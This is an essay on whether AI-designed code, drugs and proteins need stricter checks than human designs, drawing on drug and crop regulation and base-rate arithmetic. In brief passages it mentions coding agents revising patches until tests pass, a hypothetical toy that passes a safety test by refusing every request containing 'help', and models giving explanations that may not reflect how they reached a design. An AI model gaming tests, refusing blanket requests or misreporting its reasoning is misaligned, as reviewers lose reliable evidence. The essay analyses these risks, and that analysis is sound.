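# Should AI-Generated Designs Face Different Scrutiny from Human Designs?

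## What AI design tools make and how designs are checked

An AI design tool is software that uses a trained model to turn a stated goal into a design, such as a computer program, a drug molecule, a protein, a material, a circuit or a mechanical part. Programmers, chemists and engineers have long checked designs before anyone relied on them, using methods developed with human designers in mind. Models now write most of the new code at some large companies and contribute to a growing number of drug candidates, so companies and regulators have to decide whether those methods are adequate for AI-generated designs.

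Suppose two patches (small changes to a program) fix the same bug in a payment system, and both pass all of the project's automated tests. A programmer spent an afternoon on one. A coding agent, which is a language model running in a loop with access to files and tools, wrote the other in ten minutes. The programmer can explain to a reviewer why they chose this fix over another, and has a track record with colleagues. The agent may have found its fix by trial and error. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub, describes the usual procedure: the model proposes a change, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, often until the tests pass, and the user may have asked it to write the tests too. Tired programmers also keep changing code until the tests pass. Should the reviewer examine the agent's patch more closely? Many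 people would say that a reviewer should judge the code and ignore the author, which may well be right but assumes that the tests and the reviewer would catch whatever is wrong with either patch.

### What the tools produce, and how much of it

AI design tools have gone furthest in software. Programmers first used models to finish a line or block of code as they typed. Agents now take on whole tasks, such as finding and fixing a bug, and return a finished set of changes. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic does not define a contribution, which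 could be a line, an edit or a bundle of changes, or give the share of Claude's code that goes into use without a human reworking it. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much human judgement goes into the code, though a fair one to who types it. According to the filing, Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

*Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Google's share rose from 25% in 2024 to 50% in the autumn of 2025 and then to 75%. Engineers approve that code before it is added to the codebase. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) also cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The two figures measure different things, so averaging them would be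 meaningless, and nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

Public code gives a wider view, if a rougher one. Robbes and colleagues looked for the traces that agents leave in 128,018 GitHub projects and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) puts the number of pull requests from agents in 2025 at nearly a million, spread over more than a hundred thousand popular repositories. (A pull request is a proposal to add a change to a project's shared code.)

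In drug discovery, an AI model may identify the target, which is the molecule in the body that a drug should act on. It may also propose the drug molecule or predict how a molecule will behave. In *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Mao and Yan (2026) describe using AI to predict which of a molecule's crystal forms will be stable. According to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, companies apply the label "AI-discovered" both to candidates where AI only helped to find a starting compound and to those where it drove the whole discovery cycle.

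"AI-discovered" is a loose label, but according to a count cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 75 AI-discovered molecules entered human trials from 2015, and 67 of them were still in trials in 2023. One that has since advanced is rentosertib, a treatment for a scarring lung disease. Insilico Medicine used AI to find its target and design the molecule. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that it has reached a phase III trial, the last stage before a company applies for approval. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had fully approved no AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval, zasocitinib, should get its decision early in 2027, but people dispute whether it counts as AI-discovered because its discoverer, Nimbus,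 combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Primack and Rychlewski's September 2026 article for the news site Axios is titled *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

In protein design, models propose sequences of amino acids that should fold into a given shape or bind to a given target. In materials science, they propose crystal structures that should be stable. Chip designers use models to lay out circuits and to write the code that describes a circuit before it is made. A mechanical engineer can give a tool the loads, fixing points and maximum weight of a bracket and get back candidate shapes, including some that no drafter would have drawn.

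### How people normally check a design

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a design meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what people need in real use. A patch can pass verification and fail validation. If the specification for the payment system reads "send every refund within five days", a patch may do that and still send money to accounts that customers have closed, because whoever wrote the specification forgot about closed accounts.

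An examination of a tool also depends on its context of use, which is the specific task and decision for which someone relies on its output. A model that predicts toxicity may be good enough for choosing which fifty of five thousand molecules to make first, but not nearly good enough for setting the first human dose. Provenance is the record of where a design came from, including the tool, the inputs and the people involved.

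A software team checks a change mostly by running automated tests, which feed the program chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A colleague then reads the pull request and approves it or sends it back. After release, the team watches for errors and can often undo a bad change quickly. This is one reason software teams accept lighter checks than drug companies do.

A drug candidate goes through laboratory and animal studies and then three phases of human trials. According to FDA figures on AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in as many as several hundred patients, and about 33% move on. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% move on. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter trials succeed in all three phases. *Big Data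 and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the chance for cancer drugs lower, at less than 5%, and reports that the three phases take an average of 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including the cost of failed programmes. Drug regulators therefore already assume that most candidates will fail, whoever designed them. AI-assisted candidates have needed the same laboratory work as others. Every one listed in *Computer-aided drug discovery* relied on extensive medicinal chemistry and experimental validation to reach trials.

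For a bridge or an engine part, an engineer calculates the loads, adds a safety margin, simulates the part and then tests prototypes, sometimes until they break. Chip designers rely heavily on simulation, because a mistake they find after manufacture can mean scrapping a whole production run. A materials scientist has to make the material, confirm that it has the predicted structure, and measure its properties.

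*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025), a paper about regulating AI systems rather than the designs they produce, argues that successful test regimes rely on a causal theory to extend results from a few tests to the many situations nobody tested. US rules, for example, require crash tests at about 56 km/h. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at that speed should, in this simplified account, protect them at lower speeds too. Drug trial designers likewise choose patients by weight and other traits because pharmacology gives them reason to expect similar patients to respond similarly.

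No such law applies to code. A program can correctly handle orders of 100 and 200 items and fail at 150. Reviewers read the code to check how it handles untested inputs, and in practice they also rely on what they know about how people write programs and where people make mistakes. That knowledge is a less reliable guide to AI-written code.

Two more terms make it possible to say how much. The defect rate is the share of designs that contain a fault. An escaped defect is a fault that passes all the checks and reaches use. If a team takes in N designs, a share d of them has a fault, and the checks catch a share c of the faulty ones, then the number of faulty designs that escape is

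E = N × d × (1 − c)

Suppose a team receives 1,000 patches a year, 10% of them are faulty, and tests and review catch 90% of the faulty ones. Ten faulty patches escape. If the team receives 10,000 patches of the same quality and checks them just as well, 100 escape. If the reviewers, with ten times as much to read, catch only 80%, then 200 escape. At the original 90% catch rate, the number would return to ten only if the share of faulty patches fell to 1%. These figures are invented; later sections give measured ones.

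### Novelty, volume and opaque origin

People who think AI designs are a special case usually point to one or more of three features.

An AI model may propose a design unlike any that people have experience with. *Artificial intelligence and anti-cancer drugs* describes generative models that create chemical structures outside existing libraries, and cautions that many reports of success rest on the tools' own internal scores, so the molecules still need experiments. A new kind of design can fail in a way that nobody thought to test for, but this was true of human designs long before AI. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State made its deck unusually slender, and in November 1940, four months after it opened, a moderate wind twisted it apart in a kind of motion that their calculations had not covered. AI designs are also not always very new. *Big Data and Artificial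 Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* repeats a point by Bender and colleagues that most AI-derived drug programmes work on established disease biology and chemistry.

The evidence for volume is much firmer, at least in software. Besides the 45-fold rise at Anthropic, Robbes and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of changes) made with an agent's help are larger than those that humans wrote alone, so reviewers have both more commits to check and more to read in each one. Claude also helps review Anthropic's code, according to Montoro's account of the filing, which reduces the load on human reviewers but means that the same kind of system both writes and checks the code. *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus lists as a risk that its models may improve faster than it can properly measure and evaluate them.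 Humans can also produce more candidates than they can check thoroughly. Chemists were using robots to screen very large libraries of compounds decades ago, and they coped by running cheap tests first and saving the expensive ones for the few compounds that passed.

Opaque origin is the least clear of the three, because people use it for two different complaints. One is that nobody can say why the model produced this design. A deep learning model holds billions of learned numbers and no explicit list of reasons. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a chatbot toy that passes a safety test by refusing every request containing the word "help", because all the dangerous requests in the test happened to contain it. They conclude that good results on a test give no assurance about how the model will behave elsewhere.

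That is a serious point about tools, but it applies only partly to designs. A bracket obeys the same physics whether a person or a model drew it, and an engineer can test it under load. A reviewer can read a software patch. Molecules are harder to check, but medicine has long used human discoveries that no one could fully explain. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder since the mid-twentieth century, and researchers still debate how it works.

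The other complaint is that nobody can tell whether a model was involved. This problem also predates AI, since programmers have long pasted code from websites without saying so.

### Four views, and where they part

On the same-test view, checks should depend on what a design is and does, whoever or whatever made it. On the extra-check view, AI origin is itself a reason to check a design more. On the tool-approval view, the amount of checking should depend on the evidence for the tool in that particular use. On the responsible-person view, designers may use any tool as long as a named person answers for the design and keeps a record of its origin.

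Much of the disagreement is over two factual questions: whether AI designs fail more often than human ones, and whether they fail in different ways. A higher failure rate raises d in the formula above, which is a direct argument for more checking. A different mix of failure modes (the ways a design goes wrong) is a subtler argument, because reviewers can miss more faults in one set of patches than in another with the same defect rate. For example, a reviewer with ten years' practice at spotting human mistakes may miss one that no human would make.

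Whether existing checks catch the failures depends on c, which probably varies a lot by field. A phase 3 trial measures what happens to patients, whatever the designer's habits. Code review depends far more on what the reviewer expects and how much time they have. Someone could therefore consistently support the same tests for AI and human designs in drugs, but extra checks for AI designs in code.

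The remaining dispute is over whether anyone can know a design's origin. The same-test view doesn't require that knowledge, but rules that demand extra checks for AI designs or a record of origin do. Coding agents often sign their work, for instance by listing themselves as co-author of a commit, but Robbes and colleagues note that users can turn these marks off and that autocomplete tools leave no explicit traces. The alternative is to infer origin from the code itself. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) ran a trained classifier over 80 million GitHub commits and estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions from the United States by December 2024. A classifier that makes some errors can still give a fair national average but be wrong about the particular patch a reviewer has to approve.

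## The case for testing every design the same way

People who favor testing every design the same way argue that the harm a design does depends on its properties, whoever made it. A patch loses a customer's refund because of what its code does with a closed account, and a drug injures a liver because of how the molecule behaves there. If a programmer and a coding agent wrote the same twelve lines, the payment system would run identically with either version. On this view, checkers should look for harmful properties and check more where the potential harm is greater.

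A rule that depends on origin can let dangerous designs through and delay harmless ones. Suppose a company sends every AI-written patch to its security specialists but lets human-written patches through once a colleague approves them. An employee forgets a permission check in the login code, and the patch goes live that afternoon. An agent's correction of a spelling mistake on the help page waits a week for a specialist. If the company had instead sent the specialists every patch that touches the login code, they would have reviewed the dangerous patch and not the harmless one. Its programmers would also have had no reason to hide their use of an agent.

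Medicine regulators have worked roughly this way for decades, while regulators of genetically modified crops have spent about as long arguing over whether they should.

### Medicines

Regulators expect the same kinds of evidence for every drug, whether its makers found it in mould, in soil from Easter Island or by luck. Chemists first test a candidate on isolated proteins and cells. Toxicologists then give it to animals, usually of two species, to see which organs it damages and at what dose. To start human trials, the company sends the regulator these results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. The human trials then run in three phases.

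People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as "AI-discovered," but FDA reviewers can decide on the drug without settling that question, because they will judge it by what it did in patients. If the law required an extra study for AI-discovered drugs, someone would first have to decide whether zasocitinib was one, and Nimbus would have had a good reason to credit the discovery to its physics-based simulation rather than to AI.

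The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, takes a similar approach to drug discovery. Its *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) sorts uses of AI by what happens if the model performs badly. In discovery, the regulatory impact can be low if poor performance affects only the developer. If a model proposes fifty useless molecules, for example, the company loses some months of chemistry work, but no patient takes any of them. If the model's results become part of the evidence for approval, however, the EMA expects the company to follow the principles for non-clinical development, the laboratory and animal stage. The company should also review its models and datasets for bias, including bias against people with less common genetic variants.

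The agency demands more of a model the more directly its output affects patients or the approval decision. It singles out models of safety and efficacy that help companies design the first human trial. For a high-risk use within a trial, it may ask for the full model architecture, the training data and the development logs, unless it has already qualified the method for that use. In a late-stage trial, the company has to freeze its models before anyone learns which patients got the drug, and the agency does not accept a model that keeps learning during the trial.

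Suppose a generative model designs one drug candidate, and the company tests it in rats and dogs as usual. A chemist designs another by hand, and the company uses a model's toxicity predictions to help choose the first human dose. Under the agency's approach, the chemist's molecule should raise more questions about AI than the AI-designed one. That fits the same-test view well, because the toxicity model is part of the test, and anyone who wants to rely on tests needs them to be accurate.

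In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) restates that regulators authorise drugs that have demonstrated quality, efficacy and safety, and whose benefits outweigh their risks. It covers AI that companies use to generate or analyse evidence, in phases from non-clinical work to manufacturing. It does not list discovery as one of these phases, and the FDA also left discovery out of its 2025 draft guidance.

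Much of the content also appears in the reflection paper, such as matching the amount of validation to the risk and defining a clear context of use. The principles give Europe and the United States a common text, and they spell out some duties that are easy to neglect. Companies should assess the complete system, including how people work with the model, re-evaluate it on a schedule in case new data have come to differ from its training data, and explain its limits in plain language to users and patients. The text contains no thresholds or procedures, though, and the agencies present it as a foundation for later standards.

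One use of AI in the reflection paper does not fit the usual sequence of trials well. The agency foresees AI that tailors treatment to a patient, which could go as far as designing a new variant of a product. Nobody can run the three ordinary phases of trials on a medicine for one person. The agency says that medicines regulators will consider the product's safety and efficacy together with the AI application, so in practice they would have to examine the tool.

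For ordinary drugs, the precedent is strong because the tests are so demanding. Human trials weed out most candidates, so knowing who designed a molecule adds little to the results. Origin might matter more if the tests were weaker.

### Crops: process or product

The dispute over crops is closer to the one about AI designs. Some people want regulators to look at the process and require extra checks for any genetically engineered plant. Others want them to look at the product, meaning the plant and its traits, whether a breeder got those traits by crossing, radiation or inserting a gene.

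In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) took plant health, the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and the FDA took food. According to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026), a central principle was that agencies should regulate products based on their characteristics and potential risks, not the process used to create them.

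In practice the USDA chose which plants to review by their origin. Under rules its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) first issued in 1987, an engineered plant needed a permit if the plant itself, the source of its new DNA or the carrier that took the DNA into the cell was a plant pest. Genetic engineers often used *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants, as the carrier, so many early engineered crops needed permits. An engineer who shot the same gene into the cell on tiny metal particles could avoid this requirement. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn-care company Scotts that its herbicide-tolerant bluegrass was exempt for a similar reason.

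Once a plant came under the rules, APHIS judged the product itself. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, APHIS asks whether the plant is unlikely to pose a greater pest risk than its comparator, and has to release it from regulation if it is not a plant pest. A plant's origin therefore determined whether it was tested but had little to do with whether it passed. APHIS eventually concluded that this was the wrong way to choose which plants to test, the same complaint made about the company's login code. In its 2020 rule, APHIS wrote that its evaluations had given evidence that using a plant pest as a donor or carrier did not make the resulting plant a pest risk, and that newer techniques used no plant pests but might still produce plants that posed a risk.

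Canada went furthest towards regulating the product rather than the method used to make it. Its Seeds Regulations single out plants with novel traits, meaning traits that are new to that species in Canada and could affect the environment, however the breeder produced them. A canola that breeders made herbicide-tolerant with chemical mutagens, without genetic engineering, must go through the same kind of assessment as one with an inserted gene. A drawback is that some conventional breeders face an assessment they would avoid in the United States.

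In 2001 the EU chose to regulate genetically altered organisms according to how they were made. Directive 2001/18/EC covers organisms whose genetic material people have altered in ways that mating and natural recombination do not. Legislators exempted older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutants, because these had a long safety record. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer methods of mutagenesis did not qualify for the exemption. A breeder could therefore sell a plant with random mutations from gamma rays as an ordinary variety, but needed authorisation for a genetically modified organism (GMO) if the gene-editing tool CRISPR had changed a single letter of the plant's DNA. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, write that complying with the GMO rules often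 costs several tens of millions of euros, which in practice keeps out all but large multinationals.

The exemption makes some sense, because a technique's record is evidence about the plants it produces, and gene editing had a short record in 2018. People who favor the same tests for every design have to explain why a missing record should not count. For crops, they could point to research by 2018. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2016 review of some 900 studies by a committee of the US National Academies, found no substantiated evidence that foods from engineered crops were less safe than other foods. It recommended that regulators look at the product and require safety testing of any new variety with novel and potentially hazardous characteristics, whether or not the breeder intended them. It also suggested comparing a new variety's genes, proteins and other molecules with those of existing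 varieties, to detect changes that testers had not thought to look for.

The 2020 US rule went a good way in that direction. APHIS exempted some plants that conventional breeders could have produced and reviewed the rest according to risk, which the USDA said took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered and gene-edited plants would escape any oversight. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck the rule down. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*, the court faulted APHIS for failing to analyse conflicting scientific evidence about the conventional-breeding exemption. Because that finding concerns how the agency justified its rule, it leaves open whether process or product is the better basis for regulation. The court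 also left in place the exemptions already granted to at least 99 plants.

The older rules then came back into force, and the USDA is still applying them. In October 2026 it concluded that it need not regulate a marigold engineered to produce red flowers (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Deregulates African Marigold Engineered to Produce Red Flowers*). A breeder who got the same red by crossing would have needed no federal decision. In November the agency was inviting comments on a petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*). Slides that APHIS presented in February 2026 show that developers must petition for every new transformation event (each separate insertion of DNA), even if the product is the same as before.

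The agency wants to change this. Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that an interim rule to cut repeat reviews reached the White House budget office in June 2026. A month earlier, the USDA wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that decades of evaluating engineered plants and microorganisms had not revealed materially different risks from conventional ones, and it raised the larger question of whether to keep distinguishing the two at all. The notice received more than 1,100 comments. The USDA's statement is good evidence for testing every design the same way, but it concerns only plant-pest risk, one of the harms a new crop might do.

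The EU has also changed its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) creates two categories for plants that breeders make by targeted editing, or by inserting genes from the pool that conventional breeders already use. Category 1 is for plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The criteria limit the size of the genetic changes, and limit their number in proportion to how many copies of the genome the plant carries. Regulators look only at the finished plant, so a change that was later removed does not count. Category 1 plants are exempt from the GMO rules but still come under ordinary seed and food law, which includes a risk assessment for any food whose composition has changed significantly. Category 2 plants are all the others, and they stay under an adapted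 form of the GMO rules. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028, so the 2018 position holds until then.

One reason for the change was that nobody could reliably enforce the old law. No laboratory method can distinguish a gene-edited plant from a conventionally bred one with identical DNA. A reviewer trying to find out whether a programmer used autocomplete has much the same problem.

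The EU rules still take account of how a plant was made, though. A developer has to prove that an edited plant meets the criteria before planting it in a field trial, sellers must label the seed, and organic farmers may not use it for now. Plants edited for herbicide tolerance cannot enter category 1. The regulation's explanation is that careless use of such crops can lead to resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique". If so, a conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plant carries the same danger, yet it does not need this authorisation. A consistent product rule would cover both, as Canada's does. Some critics think the EU has already loosened its rules too much. *New GMOs* (2026), an article in EUbusiness, accuses Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

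### Faults that no test finds

The crop precedent is most convincing for measurable properties. A laboratory can read an edited plant's genome, and a field trial will show whether the plant survives a herbicide. Code is harder to test because nobody can try every input, and a security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

When a test leaves faults behind, the origin of a design can say something about how many remain. If d is again the defect rate and c the catch rate, and every sound design passes, the chance that a design is faulty even though it passed is

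P = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)]

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of human patches and 20% of AI patches are faulty, and that the checks catch 90% of the faulty patches in both groups. About 1.1% of the human patches that pass would be faulty, compared with 2.4% of the AI patches, so a reviewer would still have reason to trust the AI patches less. If the checks caught 99.9% of faulty patches, the figures would be about one in 9,000 and one in 4,000, and in most projects it wouldn't matter who wrote the patch.

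The example of two identical patches is slightly misleading. Identical patches are equally safe, but reviewers almost never compare identical patches. They usually have one patch with unknown faults, and its author's record is a clue to those faults.

One reply from people who favor the same tests for every design is that crops and drugs have hidden faults too. Herbicide-resistant weeds spread only after farmers had sprayed the same chemical for years. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a one in four chance of including even one case. Drug regulators therefore monitor every drug for side effects after approval.

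Another reply is that a patch's origin is a cruder guide to its risk than its size, the files it touches and what would happen if it failed. Commits that programmers make with an agent's help tend to be larger, so a rule that gives large patches more review would already direct more attention to them. It would also catch very large patches that people write alone. I find this the most persuasive of the replies for everyday software work, but it works only to the extent that a patch's visible features predict its hidden faults. A rule about size will not help if agents' small, harmless-looking patches fail more often than people's.

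The history of crops also gives some reason to doubt that a design's origin will remain a useful clue to its risk. The USDA needed decades of evaluations to conclude that "engineered", which seemed like a useful warning about a crop in 1987, was of little use. Coding agents and generative chemistry have no comparable record yet, and they change much faster than a breeding technique does.

### Tests built around human mistakes

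Critics of the same-test view also point out that today's tests are not neutral. Programmers wrote their checklists after seeing other programmers fail, so the catch rate c may be lower for a model's patches, making it much easier for a flawed one to pass the same test by accident.

People who favor the same test for every design reply that the test should be improved and then applied to everyone. For example, in the late 1950s doctors began to give pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative, and more than 10,000 babies were born with malformed limbs or other injuries. Regulators came to expect studies in pregnant animals for all new drugs that women of childbearing age might take, not just for sedatives or drugs from the company that made thalidomide. Those studies have since caught dangers in many kinds of drugs. Likewise, if agents turn out to call software libraries that do not exist, a team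 can add an automatic check for missing libraries and run it on every patch. Running the check on human code takes almost no effort and will occasionally catch a typing error.

Testing every design the same way works less well when the check takes a person's time. Suppose agents wrote 400 of a team's 1,000 patches, and reviewers need an extra half hour per patch to look for a kind of mistake that people rarely make. Checking the agents' patches would take 200 hours. Checking all the patches would take 500, and the team would spend the additional 300 hours looking for mistakes that probably aren't there. Few teams would do it. They would more likely drop the check or limit it to the agents' patches, which is the extra-check view in practice.

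A team can add a check for a new kind of mistake only after someone has noticed it. Regulators, for example, asked for better tests after thalidomide had harmed people. Sending AI designs to a second reviewer does not fully solve this problem, since a reviewer who does not know what to look for may miss the same fault.

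## The case for extra checks on AI designs

People who want extra checks on AI designs start from the point that passing a test can justify less confidence in an AI design than in a human one, even if the test works equally well on both. This gap in confidence was small in the earlier example of faulty patches, but it can be much wider when most of the designs being tested are bad.

### What a pass is worth

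The numbers in this example are invented. A laboratory wants a protein that binds to a virus, and its test passes 90% of good designs and, by mistake, 1% of bad ones. A model proposes 10,000 proteins, of which 1% are good. The test passes 90 of the 100 good ones and 99 of the 9,900 bad ones, so under half of those that pass are good. A group of biochemists proposes 100 proteins, of which 20% are good. The test passes 18 of the 20 good ones and about 1 of the 80 bad ones, so about 96% of those that pass are good.

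The difference comes entirely from the share of good designs among those that enter the test. If that share is s, then

share of good designs among those that pass = 0.9s / [0.9s + 0.01(1 − s)]

| Good designs entering the test | Good designs among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% |

The formula has no term for AI. A biochemist who tested 10,000 proteins at random would probably do worse than the model, and a reviewer should trust any that passed even less. AI matters because it makes candidates quick to produce. Someone who spends a week on each design tends to drop poor ideas early, while someone with a generative model can test every candidate.

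Real tools can do much better than 1%. The developers of RFdiffusion, a protein-design model, reported in 2023 that about 19% of the designs they tested in the laboratory bound their targets, close to the illustration's figure for human designs. They had first used software to discard designs that looked weak, and s counts only the designs that reach the test. A coding agent fixing a routine bug in a well-tested project also succeeds far more than 1% of the time. The argument applies when the task is hard, the filter before the test is poor, or nobody knows s.

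The model's batch also has an advantage, because 90 of its good proteins passed, compared with 18 in the biochemists' batch. A laboratory that can run a second test should therefore prefer the model's batch. If the second test is as accurate as the first and independent of it, about 81 good proteins and one bad one will pass, so about 99% of the proteins that pass will be good. The extra check requires 189 more tests.

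Independent tests are hard to get, though. Running the same test twice would pass many of the same bad proteins. The error rate may also rise above 1% if the tool can see the test, as a coding agent usually can when it revises a patch until the tests pass. If 5% of the bad designs got through instead of 1%, only about 15% of the model's passing designs would be good. A team can guard against this by withholding some tests from the tool.

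Whether the second test is worth its price depends on what a bad design costs. Suppose the test costs $1,000 per design and catches 99% of the bad ones. Leaving aside the good designs it wrongly rejects, the test pays for itself on the model's proteins when missing a bad one would cost more than about $1,900, and on the biochemists' proteins when it would cost more than about $24,000. Between those amounts, it makes sense to give the second test only to the model's designs. Above $24,000, every design should get it. A bad drug costs far more than that, which helps to explain why drug regulators can ignore who designed a molecule.

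### A designer who cannot be relied on to explain

In an ordinary code review, the reviewer can ask why a program sends a refund before checking the account. If the programmer replies that they hadn't thought of closed accounts, the reviewer has found a fault without running the code. The conversation is itself a test, fairly independent of the automated ones.

An agent will also explain its design when asked. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, an opinion piece about medicine manufacturing, points out that this explanation is more output from the model and may not describe the computation that produced the design. A plausible explanation can be worse than none if it reassures the reviewer. Drapeau adds that a model's confidence can mislead too, since a language model can give high probability to a fluent sentence that is completely wrong. On this argument,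 the reviewer of an AI patch has lost one of the usual checks, and an extra check only replaces it.

People also invent reasons after the fact, and a reviewer can often test an explanation without trusting it. If the agent claims that a function rejects closed accounts, the reviewer can try it on one. Unreliable explanations are a bigger problem when the design is hard to test, as with a protein that might provoke an immune reaction after months of use.

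### The same mistake in many products

Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told the technology newsletter Tech Brew (2026) that the bar for AI code is the human error rate. He added that errors and security holes could spread more widely if all the big cloud companies relied on the same AI coding platform. AI code can meet that bar and still carry this risk, because an average defect rate doesn't show whether the same defects occur at many companies.

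Suppose 100 companies each write their own login code, and each has a 1% chance of making a particular security mistake. On average one company makes it, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in a million. Now suppose all 100 use one model, which has a 1% chance of making the mistake for everybody. The average is still one company, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are vulnerable at once, and an attacker who finds the flaw in one product can try it on the rest. Real models vary their answers from request to request, so the actual risk is somewhere between these two cases.

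Shared mistakes existed before AI, but the ones AI models make may be harder to trace. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library that exposed about half a million websites. The owners of those sites could check whether they ran the library and then update it. If a model has written the same flawed function into thousands of programs, there may be no list of the programs that need fixing.

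Reading each design more carefully may not reveal a systematic mistake. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, Bhandari, a consultant, describes a drug manufacturer that used a model to sort production incidents by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each one looked reasonable. Bhandari's review then compared several months of results by site and found that the model had rated every incident at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When an incident report lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model scored the incident low.

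That model classified incidents rather than producing designs, but reviewers of AI designs also usually see one item at a time. The useful extra check is to examine a few hundred outputs from the same tool together.

### A short record

A colleague whose last 300 patches had no serious faults very probably has a fault rate below 1%. If an agent's first 20 patches also had none, its fault rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence in both cases. The agent may be better than the colleague, but the team doesn't know that yet. Many teams already read a new employee's work more closely for the first few months, and supporters of extra checks would treat an agent in much the same way.

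An AI agent differs from a new employee in two ways. It can produce 300 patches in days, so a team could build a track record for it quickly, although some faults take months to show. An employee also remains the same person from year to year, but Drapeau notes that a supplier hosting a model can change the model, its standing instructions or its safety filters on its own schedule. The customer's track record may then describe a system that is no longer in use.

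### Rules that AI use triggers

Some open-source projects have acted on this view. Gentoo, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. Gentoo's council cited copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*. NetBSD, another operating system, classes code from language models as "tainted code", which nobody may add without written approval from the core developers. The Linux kernel project, by contrast, accepts AI-assisted patches if a person takes responsibility for them.

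The argument from identical patches fails for copyright, one of Gentoo's reasons. Copyright law generally allows a programmer to independently write the same twelve lines as somebody else, but reproducing those lines from a model's training data may be infringement. The program runs identically in both cases, so a project can't determine by testing the code whether it may distribute it. For this kind of harm, a design's origin matters in itself, not only as a clue to hidden faults. How often models reproduce protected code and who is liable are separate questions, but a small volunteer project with no lawyers has reason to be cautious about them.

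The best-known European example concerns making medicines, not designing them. Draft Annex 22 is a proposed addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines for drug factories. It covers AI in critical tasks, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. In these tasks, manufacturers could use only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical tasks. Manufacturers could use them in other tasks if qualified people check that the output suits its purpose. The draft would therefore allow a company to make a drug that a generative model had designed, but not to let a chatbot decide whether a batch was fit to sell.

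This is narrower than a rule against AI, because it depends on the type of model. Drapeau suggests why generative models are difficult for the drafters. Manufacturers must show that the test data was not used in training, which they can't do for a model that someone else trained on much of the web. They must also detect changes to the model, which may be impossible if the supplier controls it.

Where the draft allows AI, two of its clauses let a manufacturer test a model less if it more closely monitors the person using it, who in some cases must review every output. Bhandari thinks the monitoring is harder than the testing, because drug companies have much more practice at testing software than at showing that a reviewer is consistent.

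The ban on generative AI may not remain in the final version of Annex 22. The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to EMA (2026) notes from a February meeting, industry representatives asked for generative AI to be allowed in critical tasks under a robust, risk-based framework. In announcing a workshop held on 30 June and 1 July 2026, the agency acknowledged that the consultation had suggested support for such uses and said it was still considering the implications. Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November, when Bhandari's article appeared, and EMA minutes from June give early 2027 as the planned publication date.

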